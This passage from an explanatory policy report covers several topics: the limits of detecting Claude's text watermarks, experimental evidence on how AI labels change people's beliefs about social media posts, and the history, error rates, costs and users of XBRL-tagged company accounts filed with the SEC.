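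A correct detection can also mislead a university. Claude's translations carry a full watermark because Claude chooses every word, even though the European Commission's guidelines treat translation as standard editing that needs no mark. A student who wrote her essay in Portuguese and had Claude translate it would look the same in a watermark check as one who asked Claude for the whole essay. Earp, an ethicist, argues in *Watermarks are not the solution* (2026) that even flawless detection might not track how much of the thinking a person did. CEPA, a policy institute, expects similar trouble when employers judge reports or recruiters judge cover letters.

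Limiting the detector to long texts, and giving no result for short ones, would address the false alarms more directly. In the 65% model, a typical marked text of 1,000 words scores about 9.5, so a public tool could require a score of 4.24 and still catch nearly every unedited text of that length. The Code allows companies to restrict text detectors only temporarily and only "to the extent" that they are less reliable, which arguably doesn't permit restrictions for long passages.

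Another reason for companies to restrict access is that someone who wants to pass off marked text as her own could use an open detector to check whether her edits had removed the mark. Public image detectors carry the same risk, but companies have opened them anyway. California's law doesn't cover text, but it lets providers set reasonable limits on access to prevent malicious use, and similar limits might work for text.

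In *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, Stellman (2026) objects that ordinary readers are left out. Anthropic watermarks text from supported models everywhere because it can't yet limit the marking to one region, so people all over the world are reading marked text they can't check.

The restriction also affects people accused of using AI. A student whose university has the detector can't run it on her own essay, or on one she wrote before AI writing tools existed to see whether her style triggers it. The signed result that the Code provides for would let her confirm which text the university tested, but she would need access to the detector to find out how often it is wrong about writing like hers.

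## What people do when they see an AI label

Most viewers will never run the picture of the flooded station through a detector, so its hidden mark helps them only if a platform displays a notice. How much they lose without a notice depends on what it would have changed. Researchers have studied this by showing people posts with and without labels. In these experiments, the labeled posts always display their labels, which may not happen on real platforms.

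### Noticing the label and understanding it

Some people miss an AI label even when it is right under the picture. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, tested labels on 3,223 Americans in October 2023 and another 4,356 that December. Each person saw one social media post with a misleading AI image that had circulated online, either unlabeled or with a small banner under the picture. Some said afterwards that they hadn't noticed the banner at first, although they had only one post to look at. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025), in *AI Images, Labels and News Demand*, gave 2,870 UK adults the same news article with either a news agency's photograph or a matching AI image, and varied whether the picture had a credit or label. Participants later had a poor memory of where the picture had come from.

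People who notice a label mostly understand its literal meaning. In *Labeling Synthetic Content* (2025), Gamage, Sewwandi and colleagues showed 911 participants either one of ten label designs or no label. Every design led people to believe that AI had made or edited the content, although they trusted some designs more than others.

But people also take the label as a comment on whether the post is true. Wittenberg and colleagues asked participants what their label had helped them understand. "AI-generated" was better than "Misleading" at explaining how the image was made, by 0.65 standard deviations. A standard deviation is the typical spread of people's answers, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. On average, though, participants said that every label, including "AI-generated", had at least somewhat helped them tell whether the content was true or false,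 even though "AI-generated" gives no information about that.

### Belief in misleading posts

Labels make people believe misleading AI images less, but the effect is usually small. Wittenberg and colleagues showed participants a post, gave them an unrelated task, and then asked how much they believed the post's main claim. In the October experiment, the "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 SD and "Manipulated" lowered it by 0.27 SD. The strongest label in the December experiment, which stated that the image was generated by AI and could mislead, lowered belief by 0.34 SD.

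Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found a somewhat larger effect for the plain label. They showed 877 German Instagram users twelve Instagram-style posts, six with real news photographs and six with pictures that AI had generated or altered. In the labelled groups, three of the six AI pictures had a label. Participants rated whether the event in each picture had taken place. The label "AI-generated" lowered the rating by 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1 (0.27 SD), and "Misleading" lowered it by almost exactly the same amount.

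In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 posts each to 1,354 participants from the EU and the US and asked whether they believed each claim, yes or no. When a false claim came with an AI image, participants correctly rejected it 82.1% of the time without a label on the image and 84.9% of the time with one. The difference was small partly because most people were already sceptical.

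A warning can have a much larger effect when the fake is convincing. The second of three experiments in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) had 275 participants and used a one-minute deepfake in which a fictional local official, John Carter, seems to admit to taking a bribe. Without a warning, 86.5% judged him guilty because of the video. Among those warned beforehand that it was a deepfake, 47.1% did. In a control group, where background noise drowned out the incriminating words, 10.4% did.

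The warning therefore removed about half of the video's influence. Some of the remaining influence was on people who believed the warning. In the third experiment, a vegan influencer seems to confess to eating meat, and half of the participants who got the warning and agreed that the video was fake still used it to conclude that she had eaten meat. This may overstate the effect in real life. Carter and the influencer are fictional, so participants had almost nothing except the video to go on and might have treated a fake confession as a clue in a story. Clark and Lewandowsky accept that they can't rule this out. Their groups were also small, and in the second experiment each condition that used the deepfake of Carter had only 34 to 40 people.

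Labels on text seem to do less against persuasion. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The messages moved opinion by 9.74 percentage points on average. Some participants were told that an AI had written the message and others that a human expert had. Of these, 92% believed the label, but neither label significantly changed how persuasive, accurate or worth sharing people found the message. This makes sense because the quality of an argument doesn't depend on who wrote it, whereas a photograph of a flood is evidence only if a camera was there. Labels on text can still affect how people judge facts. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), a representative sample of UK adults rated an article as less accurate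 when it had an AI label.

### True posts with a label and false posts without one

Every post in the experiments by Wittenberg and colleagues was misleading, so more doubt was always an improvement. Höltervennhoff and colleagues could also see when doubt was a mistake, because they paired AI images and real photographs with both true and false claims. One group saw no labels, another saw a label on every AI image, and the last saw labeling that was wrong for one in three posts.

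The table compares the group without labels to the other two groups combined. The percentages are approximate values for a typical participant and post, calculated from the coefficients of the researchers' statistical model.

| Post | Correct answers, no labels in use | Correct answers, labels in use |
|---|---|---|
| False claim, AI image | 84% | 86% |
| True claim, AI image | 45% | 40% |
| False claim, real photograph | 72% | 68% |
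| True claim, real photograph | 35% | 36% (not a significant change) |

People seem to have judged whether a claim was true partly by whether its image had an AI label. If a charity illustrates its appeal after a real flood with an AI image, a label makes some people doubt that the flood happened. The absence of a label also makes a false claim a little more believable, as when someone posts a genuine photograph of an old flood and says it was taken last night. Overall, participants were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones when labels were in use, although the difference was barely statistically significant.

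There is reason for some caution about the five-point drop for true claims, because Höltervennhoff and colleagues couldn't find enough true posts with AI images and rewrote the captions of false ones instead. People may also find it odd that a real news story would need an AI picture, and this could change as such pictures become ordinary.

Wrong labels can also lead people to discount genuine recordings. When Clark and Lewandowsky put the deepfake warning on a genuine recording of Carter's confession, the share of people who judged him guilty based on the confession fell from 89.7% to 65.8%. A guilty official would therefore gain from getting a platform to label real evidence as fake. The drop was much smaller for the influencer's genuine video, from 83.3% to 78.9%.

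When California dropped its visible option, Becker argued that people would come to see unlabelled pictures as authentic. Pawelczyk and colleagues tested this and found that he was right, though the effect was small. Seeing labels on some pictures raised the perceived authenticity of unlabelled ones by 0.019 on the same scale from 0 to 1, about a fifth as much as a label lowered it for the picture that carried it. Much of that rise may be harmless or even good. Real photographs gained 0.024, which made people's judgements of them more accurate. Unlabelled AI pictures gained 0.011, which could easily be chance.

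By these numbers, labelling only some fakes still seems better than labelling none. Rijsbosch and colleagues found labels on a third of the deepfakes they identified in risk-related searches, or two unlabelled fakes for each labelled one. If each unlabelled fake gained the full 0.019, the total harm would be 0.038, against a benefit of 0.09 from the label. The harm would outweigh the benefit only with about five unlabelled fakes for each labelled one. This calculation leaves out misleading real photographs and true AI posts, where Höltervennhoff and colleagues found the harms of labelling.

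The Debrief's *AI-generated content* reports an experiment with more than 400 people in which an AI label made scientific misinformation more credible and correct science less credible. None of the other experiments found that a label made misinformation more credible. The effect may be specific to scientific claims, which people might expect a machine to handle neutrally, but the experiment needs repeating before anyone relies on the result.

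### Why a creator might leave the label off

The evidence is mixed on whether creators lose some of their audience when they declare that a video is AI-generated. Wittenberg and colleagues found that the "AI-generated" label had no significant effect on whether people said they would share, like or comment on a post, whereas "Manipulated" and "False" made them less willing to share or like it. Gamage and colleagues didn't find that labels changed engagement either, and in an experiment by Adena and colleagues, demand for a news outlet's newsletter hardly changed. Rijsbosch and colleagues, however, cite two 2026 studies, by Seeger, Wessel and Lehrer and by Carney, Riveros and Tully, as evidence that engagement can fall when content has an AI label. They point out that this could discourage disclosure.

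These findings are compatible. Wittenberg and colleagues asked people what they would do rather than observing what they did. Their first experiment estimated a drop of 0.04 SD in people's intention to share, with a margin of error from a drop of 0.15 SD to a rise of 0.08 SD. A drop near 0.15 SD would hardly matter to a researcher studying misinformation, but it could matter a lot to someone who earns money from views.

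The loss also falls unfairly on honest creators, while those who don't disclose avoid it unless the platform catches them. Platforms depend on honest creators, since creators themselves had added 42% of the AI labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found on Instagram. Meta's new penalties for unlabelled realistic content give creators a reason to disclose, but only where its software can detect such content.

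A hidden mark doesn't hurt a creator as long as nobody acts on it. Once a platform uses these marks to show viewers a notice, she faces the same possible loss as if she had declared the video AI-generated herself. She then has a reason to avoid the mark by uploading a screen recording instead of the original file.

### An icon with the details behind it

Many platforms and standards bodies favour a layered design, where clicking a small icon on the picture opens the details, because people want conflicting things. AlgoSoc, a research programme that advised the EU's working group on labelling, cites studies in which users asked which software had made an image and which parts it had changed, and others in which too much information led people to ignore warnings altogether.

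Platforms label AI content in different ways. When Young and colleagues posted an AI image with Content Credentials in February 2026, LinkedIn automatically showed a "Cr" icon that opened the provenance details. In their examples from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, a label appeared only after the uploader had opted into one, and it also linked to more information.

The most thorough test of a layered design is *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions* (Feng et al., 2023). The researchers showed 595 people in the US and UK nine images and videos in a mock Twitter feed, first without provenance information and then with an icon in the corner of each item. Clicking the icon opened a panel that showed who had made and edited the item. Participants rated each item on five-point scales in both rounds.

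The panel reduced participants' agreement with the false claims about misleading doctored pictures by 0.82 to 0.92 points, but it also lowered trust in genuine items whose records had a fault. The feed marked some records "incomplete", meaning that someone had edited the file in a program that doesn't update the record, and others "invalid", meaning that someone had tampered with the record. A genuine news story lost 1.13 points of trust when its record was invalid, compared with the same story with an intact record. Participants seem to have confused the condition of the record with the honesty of the picture. One praised the colour change for showing that there could be a problem with the image. This confusion matters because ordinary editing software can leave a record incomplete when nobody intended to deceive.

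Some of the improvement may have come from people rating the same posts twice, which gave them time to think again. The comparison between intact and invalid records avoids this problem because Feng and colleagues randomly assigned people to those versions.

The test can't show whether people would use the icon unprompted, because participants saw an illustrated introduction to it beforehand and the feed scrolled to each post and highlighted it. A couple of them said they wouldn't have noticed the icon otherwise. Testing 18 variants of its wording and design showed no significant difference in people's judgments or in how well they thought they understood it. On Meta's real platforms, people opened the details behind the "AI info" label about once in 15,000 views, so nearly all the information people get from a label is what they see without clicking. An icon that hides the word "AI" behind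 a click would therefore disclose almost nothing, which is consistent with the EU's finding that its icon worked better with a word beside it.

### From the experiment to the feed

AI labels probably have smaller effects in a feed than in the laboratory. Participants in an experiment know they will have to answer questions about the post, and researchers usually exclude those who fail an attention check. People scrolling a feed typically spend only a few seconds on each post. In a study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, the label corrected 2.8 answers in 100. If people paid as much attention on Instagram as they did in that study, and platforms labeled only a third of deepfakes, labels would correct the beliefs of fewer than one deepfake viewer in 100.

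Some differences could make the effects larger, though. Most of these participants saw one label or a handful, and nobody knows how seeing hundreds over several months would affect people. They may stop noticing labels, as has happened with other warnings, or they may learn to rely on them, which could also increase their trust in unlabelled pictures. The other content on the page matters too. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which readers trusted Airbnb hosts' profiles less for seeming AI-written only when they thought they were looking at a mixture of human and AI profiles. Real feeds are mixtures, but Wittenberg and colleagues showed each person a single post.

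Experiments on the platforms themselves would give better evidence. *Open Platform Field Experiments* (2026) compares mock feeds, where participants can scroll, like and share, with experiments on live platforms, where users often don't know they are in a study and so behave naturally. But outside researchers on a live platform can only do what any user can, such as posting similar pictures with and without an AI declaration. The cleanest test would be to switch off the labels for a random half of Instagram's users, which only Meta can do.

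### Would it be better to show people nothing?

The side effects of visible labels give some support to relying on hidden marks. *Beyond AI-Generated Labels* (2026) argues that visible labels encourage people to equate synthetic content with false content, which would stigmatise useful work such as AI-made infographics that explain complex data. Höltervennhoff and colleagues measured a case of this in their experiment, where true claims lost five points. A mark that only software reads can't have this effect, and researchers and search engines can still use it.

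Hiding the mark does the most harm when the fake itself is most harmful. Nearly nine in ten people who watched the deepfake confession without a warning held it against John Carter, compared with fewer than half of those who were warned. People also want to know where content comes from, whether or not knowing changes their beliefs. In the survey by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 75.7% of participants in the label groups wanted such labels on real platforms and 13.5% didn't.

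Whether labels do more good than harm depends largely on which content carries them. In the table above, labels added about three correct answers in 100 for false claims with AI images and removed about five in 100 for true claims with them. If believing a false claim is as bad as doubting a true one, labelling every AI image does more harm than good once true posts with AI images are more than about half as common as misleading ones. True posts may well be that common, since much AI content is made for entertainment or illustration. These figures are too rough to base a policy on, but they support labelling realistic fakes and not infographics, which is roughly what the EU requires of professionals.

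A platform can't use hidden marks alone to label only the AI-made pictures that would mislead people. The marks record that AI made a picture, whether it is a fake image of a flooded station or an honest infographic. Somebody has to judge which pictures are misleading.

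## Tagged company accounts: from two files to one document

Since 2009, US companies have had to file accounts that people can read together with figures that software can read, each marked with a standard tag in a format called XBRL (eXtensible Business Reporting Language). Anyone can compare the two versions, whereas an AI mark in a picture usually has no readable version to check it against. Errors in the tagged version were common, and in 2018 the SEC decided that both versions should go into one document.

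### One revenue figure and its tags

Tesla's annual report for 2021 lists revenue from leasing cars in 2020 as "1,052". *Reclassified to Conform* (Martin, 2026) reproduces the data attached to that number.

| Part | Entry in the file | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Printed digits | 1,052 | What a reader sees |
| Standard tag | RevenueFromContractWithCustomerExcludingAssessedTax | Revenue from customer contracts, without sales taxes |
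| Period | 1 January to 31 December 2020 | The year the figure covers |
| Unit | USD | US dollars |
| Scale | 6 | Multiply the digits by 10⁶ |
| Rounding | −6 | Accurate to the nearest million |
| Tesla's own name | AutomotiveLeasingMember | The part of the business the figure belongs to |

Software multiplies the digits by ten to the power of the scale, so 1,052 with a scale of 6 becomes $1,052,000,000. The standard tag comes from a taxonomy, a shared dictionary of accounting terms. Tesla created the last entry itself. A product's figure has the same tag as the total it belongs to, so a program that ignored Tesla's entry could mistake the leasing figure for total revenue.

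A company can also invent a tag, called a custom or extension tag, for an entire line. If Tesla had invented a tag such as "CarLeasingIncome" here, the page would look the same, but a program searching every company's accounts for the standard revenue tag would miss the figure.

### When the page is right and the data are wrong

If an employee had entered a scale of 3 instead of 6, the page would still show 1,052 in a table of millions. People would read the amount correctly, but software would read it as $1,052,000, a thousandth of the correct amount.

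Companies sometimes tag their accounts at the wrong scale. Fortune's *One step backward for corporate accountability* (2014) describes a bank whose tagged numbers were 1,000 times too large. In Compliance Week's *Errors persist into 2014 year end XBRL filings*, Alex Rapp of the data company Calcbench calls scale errors the most common problem and says many companies don't check for them. The SEC's *Sample Letter to Companies Regarding Their XBRL Disclosures* (2023) includes the case of a company that tagged its share count at one scale on the cover page and another in the balance sheet. *FRC iXBRL 2026 Update* (2026), a summary by the software vendor DataTracks, reports that the UK regulator still finds earnings per share tagged as £45 instead of 45 pence.

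Minus signs also cause errors. Apple's cash flow statement for its 2021 financial year shows the tax it paid in connection with employees' share awards as (6,556), in millions of dollars. The brackets mean that money went out, but a tag for payments already means that, so the tagged value should be positive. The SEC's *Inline XBRL Filing of Tagged Data* (2018) explains that most numeric tags are designed this way. If someone copied the brackets as a minus sign, the page would look the same, but a program that subtracts payments would subtract a negative number, treat the $6.6 billion as money received, and get Apple's cash flow wrong by $13.1 billion.

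### The trouble with two files

The SEC let companies tag their accounts voluntarily from 2005 and began to require it in 2009. A company filed its accounts as an ordinary document and attached a separate, tagged XBRL file. Some companies used software that produced both from one source. Others, or the agents they hired, copied the figures out of the finished document and tagged the copy, so they could mistype a figure that was correct in the original and had to check the two documents against each other. The rules required every tagged figure to match the readable one but did not require an outside check.

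Practice alone did not eliminate the errors. In 2010 the Journal of Accountancy reported that mistakes from the voluntary programme were continuing in compulsory filings, including those prepared by specialist financial printers. *XBRL mandate* (Du, Vasarhelyi and Zheng, 2013) examined thousands of filing errors and whether companies improved with experience. According to *Noise-Robust Financial Numerical Entity Attribute Tagging* (2026), early research found wrong amounts, missing elements and wrong signs. Errors in basic cover data did become less common, falling from nearly 5% of filings to about 2% over a few years, according to a 2015 article from Financial Executives International.

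Having a separate file also had an odd side effect. The SEC's website converted the tagged file back into a readable page, and some companies chose their tags to make that page look like the original accounts. This made the data less useful to software, and nobody needed the page, since the original was one click away.

Mutual funds had up to 15 business days to file the tagged copy of their summaries of risks and returns. Morningstar, which supplies fund data to investors, told the SEC that it copied the information by hand from the readable version because the tagged one arrived too late.

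### One document for both readers

Inline XBRL puts the tags into the web page that people read. A figure such as "1,052" appears once, with the tag wrapped around it, so people and software read the same digits and nobody has to retype them. Companies could use the format voluntarily from 2016, but only about 152, or 1.8% of filers, had done so by May 2018. The SEC then made it compulsory in stages, starting with the largest companies for periods ending on or after 15 June 2019, followed by a middle group a year later and the rest from June 2021.

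The change also makes the hidden layer easier to inspect. The SEC offers a free viewer that shows each figure's tag and period on the page and can pick out negative values, so an accountant who knows the company can look at a figure and its tag together.

In the single-document format, the scale, sign and tag for each figure are still entered separately and don't appear on the page. Several companies and firms that commented on the SEC's proposal, including the auditor EY, expected no real gain in accuracy from the new format, since companies could choose the wrong tag as easily as before.

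The SEC's early test couldn't show whether Inline reduces errors. Its staff compared a random sample of 25 Inline filings with the same companies' previous filings, looking only for values that were wrongly negative. They found one such error in an Inline filing, and that company's previous filing didn't have it. If 4% of filings had this kind of error and Inline halved the rate, the expected number in 25 filings would fall from 1 to 0.5, a difference far too small to detect. Most of the volunteers were also already producing both versions from one source, so they had the least to gain from Inline.

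Printing the accounts or pasting a table into a spreadsheet can still strip out the tags. This matters much less than it does for pictures, because the SEC keeps the original in a public archive, where anyone can retrieve the tags. The 2018 rule also dropped the requirement that companies post the tagged file on their own websites. One fund company had told the SEC that an average of three people a month opened the tagged data on its site.

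### What automatic checks catch

XBRL US, a nonprofit that promotes the format, runs a Data Quality Committee of filing agents, data companies and investors. Since 2015 the committee has published free rules that software can run on a filing before a company submits it. *How Much of a Calculation-Error Rate Is Not Arithmetic* (2026) gives two examples of what the rules flag: a cost reported as negative, and a breakdown that does not match its total. Other rules check for wrong dates. In 2021 the SEC's filing system began to issue warnings based on some of these rules.

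In a letter to the SEC, XBRL US (2025) reports that errors have declined since 2015, and that they fell more steeply for six rules after the SEC built them into its system. This is plausible, because the system warns companies while they are filing. But XBRL US was arguing for the SEC to adopt more of its rules, and the warnings began just as the last companies were moving to Inline XBRL. We therefore can't tell from the decline how much was due to the warnings and how much to the new format.

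Plenty of errors remain. In an undated article, XBRL International's *Why Tagging Errors mean Trouble* says the committee found at least one error in 34% of the most recent SEC filings. The figure sounds worse than it is, because a filing can contain thousands of tagged items. If a filing has 1,000 of them and each has the same independent chance *p* of being wrong, then

1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.34

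and *p* is about 0.0004, or four errors in every 10,000 items. Real errors cluster, since someone who gets one scale wrong may get a whole table wrong, so this is only a rough guide. It also covers only errors that the rules can detect.

Martin checked whether tagged totals add up. Companies have to declare in their filings which lines make up which totals, but the SEC's system accepts a filing even when the sum is wrong. In 2,826 annual reports from 200 randomly chosen companies, 87.7% of 104,408 declared totals added up exactly. Most of the failures occurred because a declared part had no number for that period. When every part had a number, 98.7% added up after allowing for rounding. The tagged arithmetic is therefore mostly sound, but about one total in eight will fail to add up in a program that doesn't handle missing numbers.

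Checks like these look for contradictions, so they miss errors that are consistent. If a bank tags every figure 1,000 times too large, all the totals still add up, because both sides of each sum are wrong by the same factor. Swapping two lines under the same total doesn't change the total. Martin found that Palantir had once attached three years of numbers to the wrong lines, an error that shows up when one compares successive reports. A plausible but wrong tag is harder still to detect. Toppan Merrill, a filing company that CFO Dive cites, says that software can detect some errors before filing and that only people can find others.

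The errors that the rules do catch may not matter much to investors. Foshag (2025), in *The Capital Market Effects of Machine-Readable Data Errors*, compared annual reports with and without errors under the committee's rules and found no sign that the errors widened the gap between better- and worse-informed investors or made share prices less efficient. This seems to be mainly because the errors rarely do much to obscure the accounting figures that affect a company's value. Limited use of the data by investors explained less of the result. A falling count of flagged errors is therefore a weak measure of whether the data are good enough to rely on. The finding is about average effects on the market, and an individual error, such as a share count 1,000 times too small, could still mislead someone whose program reads it.

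### Tags that only one company uses

Under the SEC's rules, a company may create its own tag only if the standard list has no appropriate one. The SEC's *U.S. GAAP* (2024) tracks how often companies do this. Custom tags made up 18% of the line-item tags in annual reports in 2017 and 17% in 2019. In 2020 the rate rose to between 19% and 21%, depending on the type of company. By 2024 it was back to 17%, and 16% among larger companies, according to a summary by XBRL US (2025). These figures exclude names like the one Tesla created for its leasing business.

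The SEC hoped that Inline XBRL would reduce custom tags, since companies no longer needed them to make a converted page look right. The rate of custom tags was the same in 2024 as in 2019, when about half of annual reports were still in the old format. Between those years, the SEC slightly changed which tags it counts. This could hide a small effect, but a large one is unlikely.

Custom tags seem to be concentrated in the notes to the accounts, where companies describe their particular circumstances, so an average of 17% doesn't mean that 17% of comparisons between companies fail. Among companies that file with the SEC under international accounting standards, XBRL US (2020) gives a custom rate of 19% for the main financial statements in 2019 and 42% when the notes are included. Comparisons of revenue should therefore work fairly well, and comparisons of details from the notes much less well.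 Small companies were once a separate problem. The SEC's *Staff Observations of Custom Tag Rates*, from 2014, found that they made up 96% of the filers who had invented more than half of their tags, and the staff attributed this partly to the software market.

Many custom tags look avoidable. *FinTagging* (2025) describes a test on nearly 200,000 custom tags from filings between 2009 and 2022. By comparing wording and meaning, software found a plausible standard tag for a substantial share of them. A plausible match isn't always correct, though, and some companies may have had good reasons for using a custom tag. *Excessive custom XBRL tag usage in 10-K filings and SEC oversight* (2025) links heavy use of custom tags to deficient disclosure more generally, and finds that SEC review reduces the problem.

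Even standard tags don't guarantee that a company's reports can be compared, because the company can change which lines it reports. For 2020, Apple's 2021 report lists $880 million from issuing shares and −$126 million as "other". The next year's report has no line for issuing shares and lists the sum, $754 million, as "other" for 2020. Both reports are correct, but a program that follows the share-issue tag finds a 2020 figure only in the first, and no rule requires Apple to publish a machine-readable link between them. Martin's method matches lines by their numbers as well as their tags, and it fills 10% more of the table than following one tag does.

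### Who vouches for the tags

In the US, auditors have to check the figures on the page but not the tags. The executives who certify a company's reports don't have to certify the tags either. The SEC kept both exclusions when it moved to Inline XBRL, although several accounting firms warned of an "expectations gap" in which readers might assume that an audit of the document covers everything inside it. Companies may say in a footnote how far an auditor was involved, but they don't have to. The tags do fall under a company's own disclosure controls, and each tagged figure must still match the page.

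The EU's European Single Electronic Format has required listed companies to publish their annual reports in Inline XBRL since 2020, though the requirement was phased in over several years. *Contemporary Accounting Research on (i)XBRL* describes it as the first mandate anywhere to require an audit of the tagged filing.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reports covered | Annual and quarterly | Annual |
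| Individual tags | Main statements and notes | Mainly the main statements |
| Notes to the accounts | Detailed tags | Mostly one tag around a block of text |
| Outside audit of the tags | Not required | Required |

Workiva, which sells filing software, told the SEC that nobody can audit tags, because choosing one is subjective and no accounting standard covers it. The EU's practice is partial evidence against that. *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026) notes that EU companies need individual tags mostly in their main statements, where the choice is usually easier. Auditing thousands of detailed tags in the notes of a US report would take more judgement and more money.

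An audit requirement doesn't remove errors at once, either. *For the EU lessons to be learned about digital filings* (2021), from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, reported scaling errors and problems with custom tags in the new EU filings. The institute still wants the tags audited because investors use them. In a survey it described to the SEC, 77% of respondents wanted assurance on tagged data.

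Without auditors to check the tags, the US relies on software and on SEC staff, who write to individual companies about errors. In 2020, CFO Dive described enforcement as limited. The SEC's system accepts balance sheets with incorrect tagged totals, but it is stricter about the tagged data it uses to calculate fees. Since 16 March 2026, it has suspended filings over some errors in that data, according to Toppan Merrill's *SEC fee data issues will now trigger filing suspensions*.

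### What tagging costs

The SEC collects several estimates that seem to contradict one another.

| Estimate | Who it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Accountants' institute survey, 2018 | 1,032 smaller companies | Median $2,500 a year, fully outsourced |
| Nasdaq survey, 2018 | 139 Nasdaq-listed and other companies | Median $7,500 per quarterly report |
| SEC, 2018 | Average company | $6,175 per filing in outside costs |
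| SEC, 2023 | Smaller and larger companies | $1,500–5,000 and $5,000–30,000 a year |
| SEC, 2022 | Average company | 53 hours of staff time per filing |
| XBRL US survey, 2025 | 26 companies | 22 hours of staff time |

The gap between the two 2018 surveys is larger than it looks, because one gives costs per year and the other per report. A company that pays $7,500 for each of its three quarterly reports spends $22,500 before the annual report, nine times the annual median in the other survey. The SEC suggests that Nasdaq's respondents included larger companies with longer accounts and more to tag. That probably explains much of the gap, since the SEC's own ranges for 2023 include both results. Medians also don't show how much the highest-paying companies spend. The SEC's 2018 rule cites early figures, apparently from the survey of smaller companies, with an average of $5,850, more than twice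 the median.

The dispute about hours is harder to resolve. The SEC estimates 53 hours per filing, and the XBRL US survey found an average of 22. At the 4.5 filings a year that the SEC assumes, that is about 240 hours a year compared with about 100. The survey covered only 26 companies, and the SEC kept its own figure partly because the sample might not be representative. Companies that prepared their tags in-house averaged about 28 hours, calculated the survey's way, and those that hired a vendor averaged about 12, not counting the vendor's time. The in-house figure is still about half of the SEC's, so outsourcing doesn't explain the whole gap. Of the companies surveyed, 61% said the work took less time than it had five years earlier.

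Merging the two files saved little work. In 2018 the SEC expected Inline XBRL to cut a company's staff time by two hours per filing and raise its outside costs by $5. Creating the file is quick, and the vast majority of the work is deciding which tag fits each figure. XBRL US says that vendors now use AI to suggest tags and that the company's accountants can check the result. *Noise-Robust Financial Numerical Entity Attribute Tagging* gives a reason to keep that check, since the examples used to train and test such tools come from past filings and include their mistakes.

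## Who uses tagged company accounts

An investor can read Tesla's leasing revenue on the page, so tagging the number is worth the cost only if a program reads the tag and does something useful with it. In an early survey for *An Evaluation of the Current State and Future of XBRL* (2012), Trevor Harris and Suzanne Morsfield of Columbia Business School questioned companies and the analysts and investors who were supposed to benefit. Most of the companies doubted that any investor used their tagged data. They thought the gains went to data aggregators, firms that collect company figures and resell them.

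Responses from the analysts and investors in the survey gave the companies some support. Two of the 26 (8%) used tagged data in their models or analyses. Even if the researchers had picked the 26 at random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 25%. Analysts might also not have known that their data supplier relied on the tags.

According to the passages that CFA Institute (2018) quotes, analysts wanted structured data quickly, especially from the notes to the accounts, but distrusted the tagged version because of its errors, its custom tags and the lack of an audit. They also had no tools that fitted the way they already worked. Harris told the magazine CFO that people who tried the data found so many errors that they went back to their old suppliers. He and Morsfield had been early supporters of the format, so their conclusion that analysts and investors might abandon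 it carries some weight. But they were describing its first three years, when the smallest companies had only just begun to tag.

### What the server logs count

The SEC logs requests for documents in EDGAR, its public filing archive, with the time and the requesting computer's internet address. Two groups of researchers used these logs to find out whether anyone opens the tagged files, and reached opposite conclusions.

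Cong, Du and Vasarhelyi (2018), in *Are XBRL files being accessed?*, counted 12,483,699 requests made between mid-2012 and early 2015 for 5,016 filings by 880 small companies. Tagged XBRL files accounted for 61% of the requests, and ordinary web, PDF or text files for 39%. The researchers concluded that investors in small companies prefer the tagged files. This result was relevant to a bill then before Congress that would have exempted many small companies from tagging. According to CFA Institute's *Structured Data* (2018), supporters of an exemption argued that nobody used these companies' data.

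Guo and Yu (2022), in *Retail Investors Use XBRL Structured Data?*, found that the ordinary web pages of annual reports were far more popular than the raw tagged files or the Excel versions. In one extreme case, the tagged data for a Google filing had only 334 downloads.

The findings conflict partly over what counts as an XBRL file. When companies still filed two versions, a visitor could open the company's own page, the readable tables that the SEC's website made from the tags, or the raw tags. Guo and Yu counted the tables separately and found that people used them more than the raw tags. Counting those tables as XBRL would give a much higher figure for XBRL use from the same clicks.

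The raw XBRL version usually came as about six files, which held the numbers, the company's own tags, and lists of labels and sums. Suppose one program downloads all six files while four people each open the web page once. If every file counts as a request, XBRL gets six of the ten requests, close to the 61% that Cong and colleagues found, even though four of the five readers chose the web page.

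Shortly before the SEC adopted Inline XBRL, CFA Institute estimated that robots made 85% of daily downloads from the archive. Researchers at the University of Notre Dame, who publish a cleaned version of the logs, treat any address that downloads 50 or more documents in a day as a robot and exclude it. They found that after this filtering, investors requested the average listed company's annual report only about 28 times right after it appeared. The total that Cong and colleagues counted works out at nearly 2,500 requests per filing, though it covers a longer period and more kinds of file. Thousands of people are unlikely to have looked at each small company's accounts, so robots probably made most of these requests.

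The choice between reasonable filters matters less. Ryans, in *Using the EDGAR log file data set*, compared three that classified 96% of users the same way, though their counts for particular annual reports could differ by up to 27%. If a stricter filter removed 27% of the XBRL requests in the small-company study and no other requests, XBRL's share would still be 53%.

Filtering out robots is also an odd way to measure this kind of use, because companies make tagged files for programs to read. If an analyst's software quickly collects the tags of 500 companies, the filter treats her as a robot and removes her, along with every data vendor. The remaining count covers only people who opened the files by hand, so it is bound to be small.

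The choice of companies probably widened the gap between the two results. Programs that work through the whole archive download files from companies of every size, while human readers concentrate on famous companies, so the tagged share should be higher among small companies. Small companies may also have more genuine users of tags, since their figures are often not worth collecting by hand. Pranav Ghai of the data company Calcbench said that small and medium-sized companies accounted for 80% of the searches on its platform, according to CFA Institute's *Financial Reporting and Analysis Today* (2017).

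The two results are compatible because programs request the tagged files in large numbers, while few individuals open them. Later logs are unlikely to add much. The SEC's *EDGAR Log File Data Set* has a gap from mid-2017 to May 2020, which includes the start of compulsory Inline XBRL. Inline XBRL puts the tags in the same document as the web page, so later requests don't show which one the reader wanted. Many users also download the SEC's combined data sets instead of individual filings. The SEC's page of combined fund data had more than 13,000 visitors in the year to February 2026.

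### Did smaller investors catch up?

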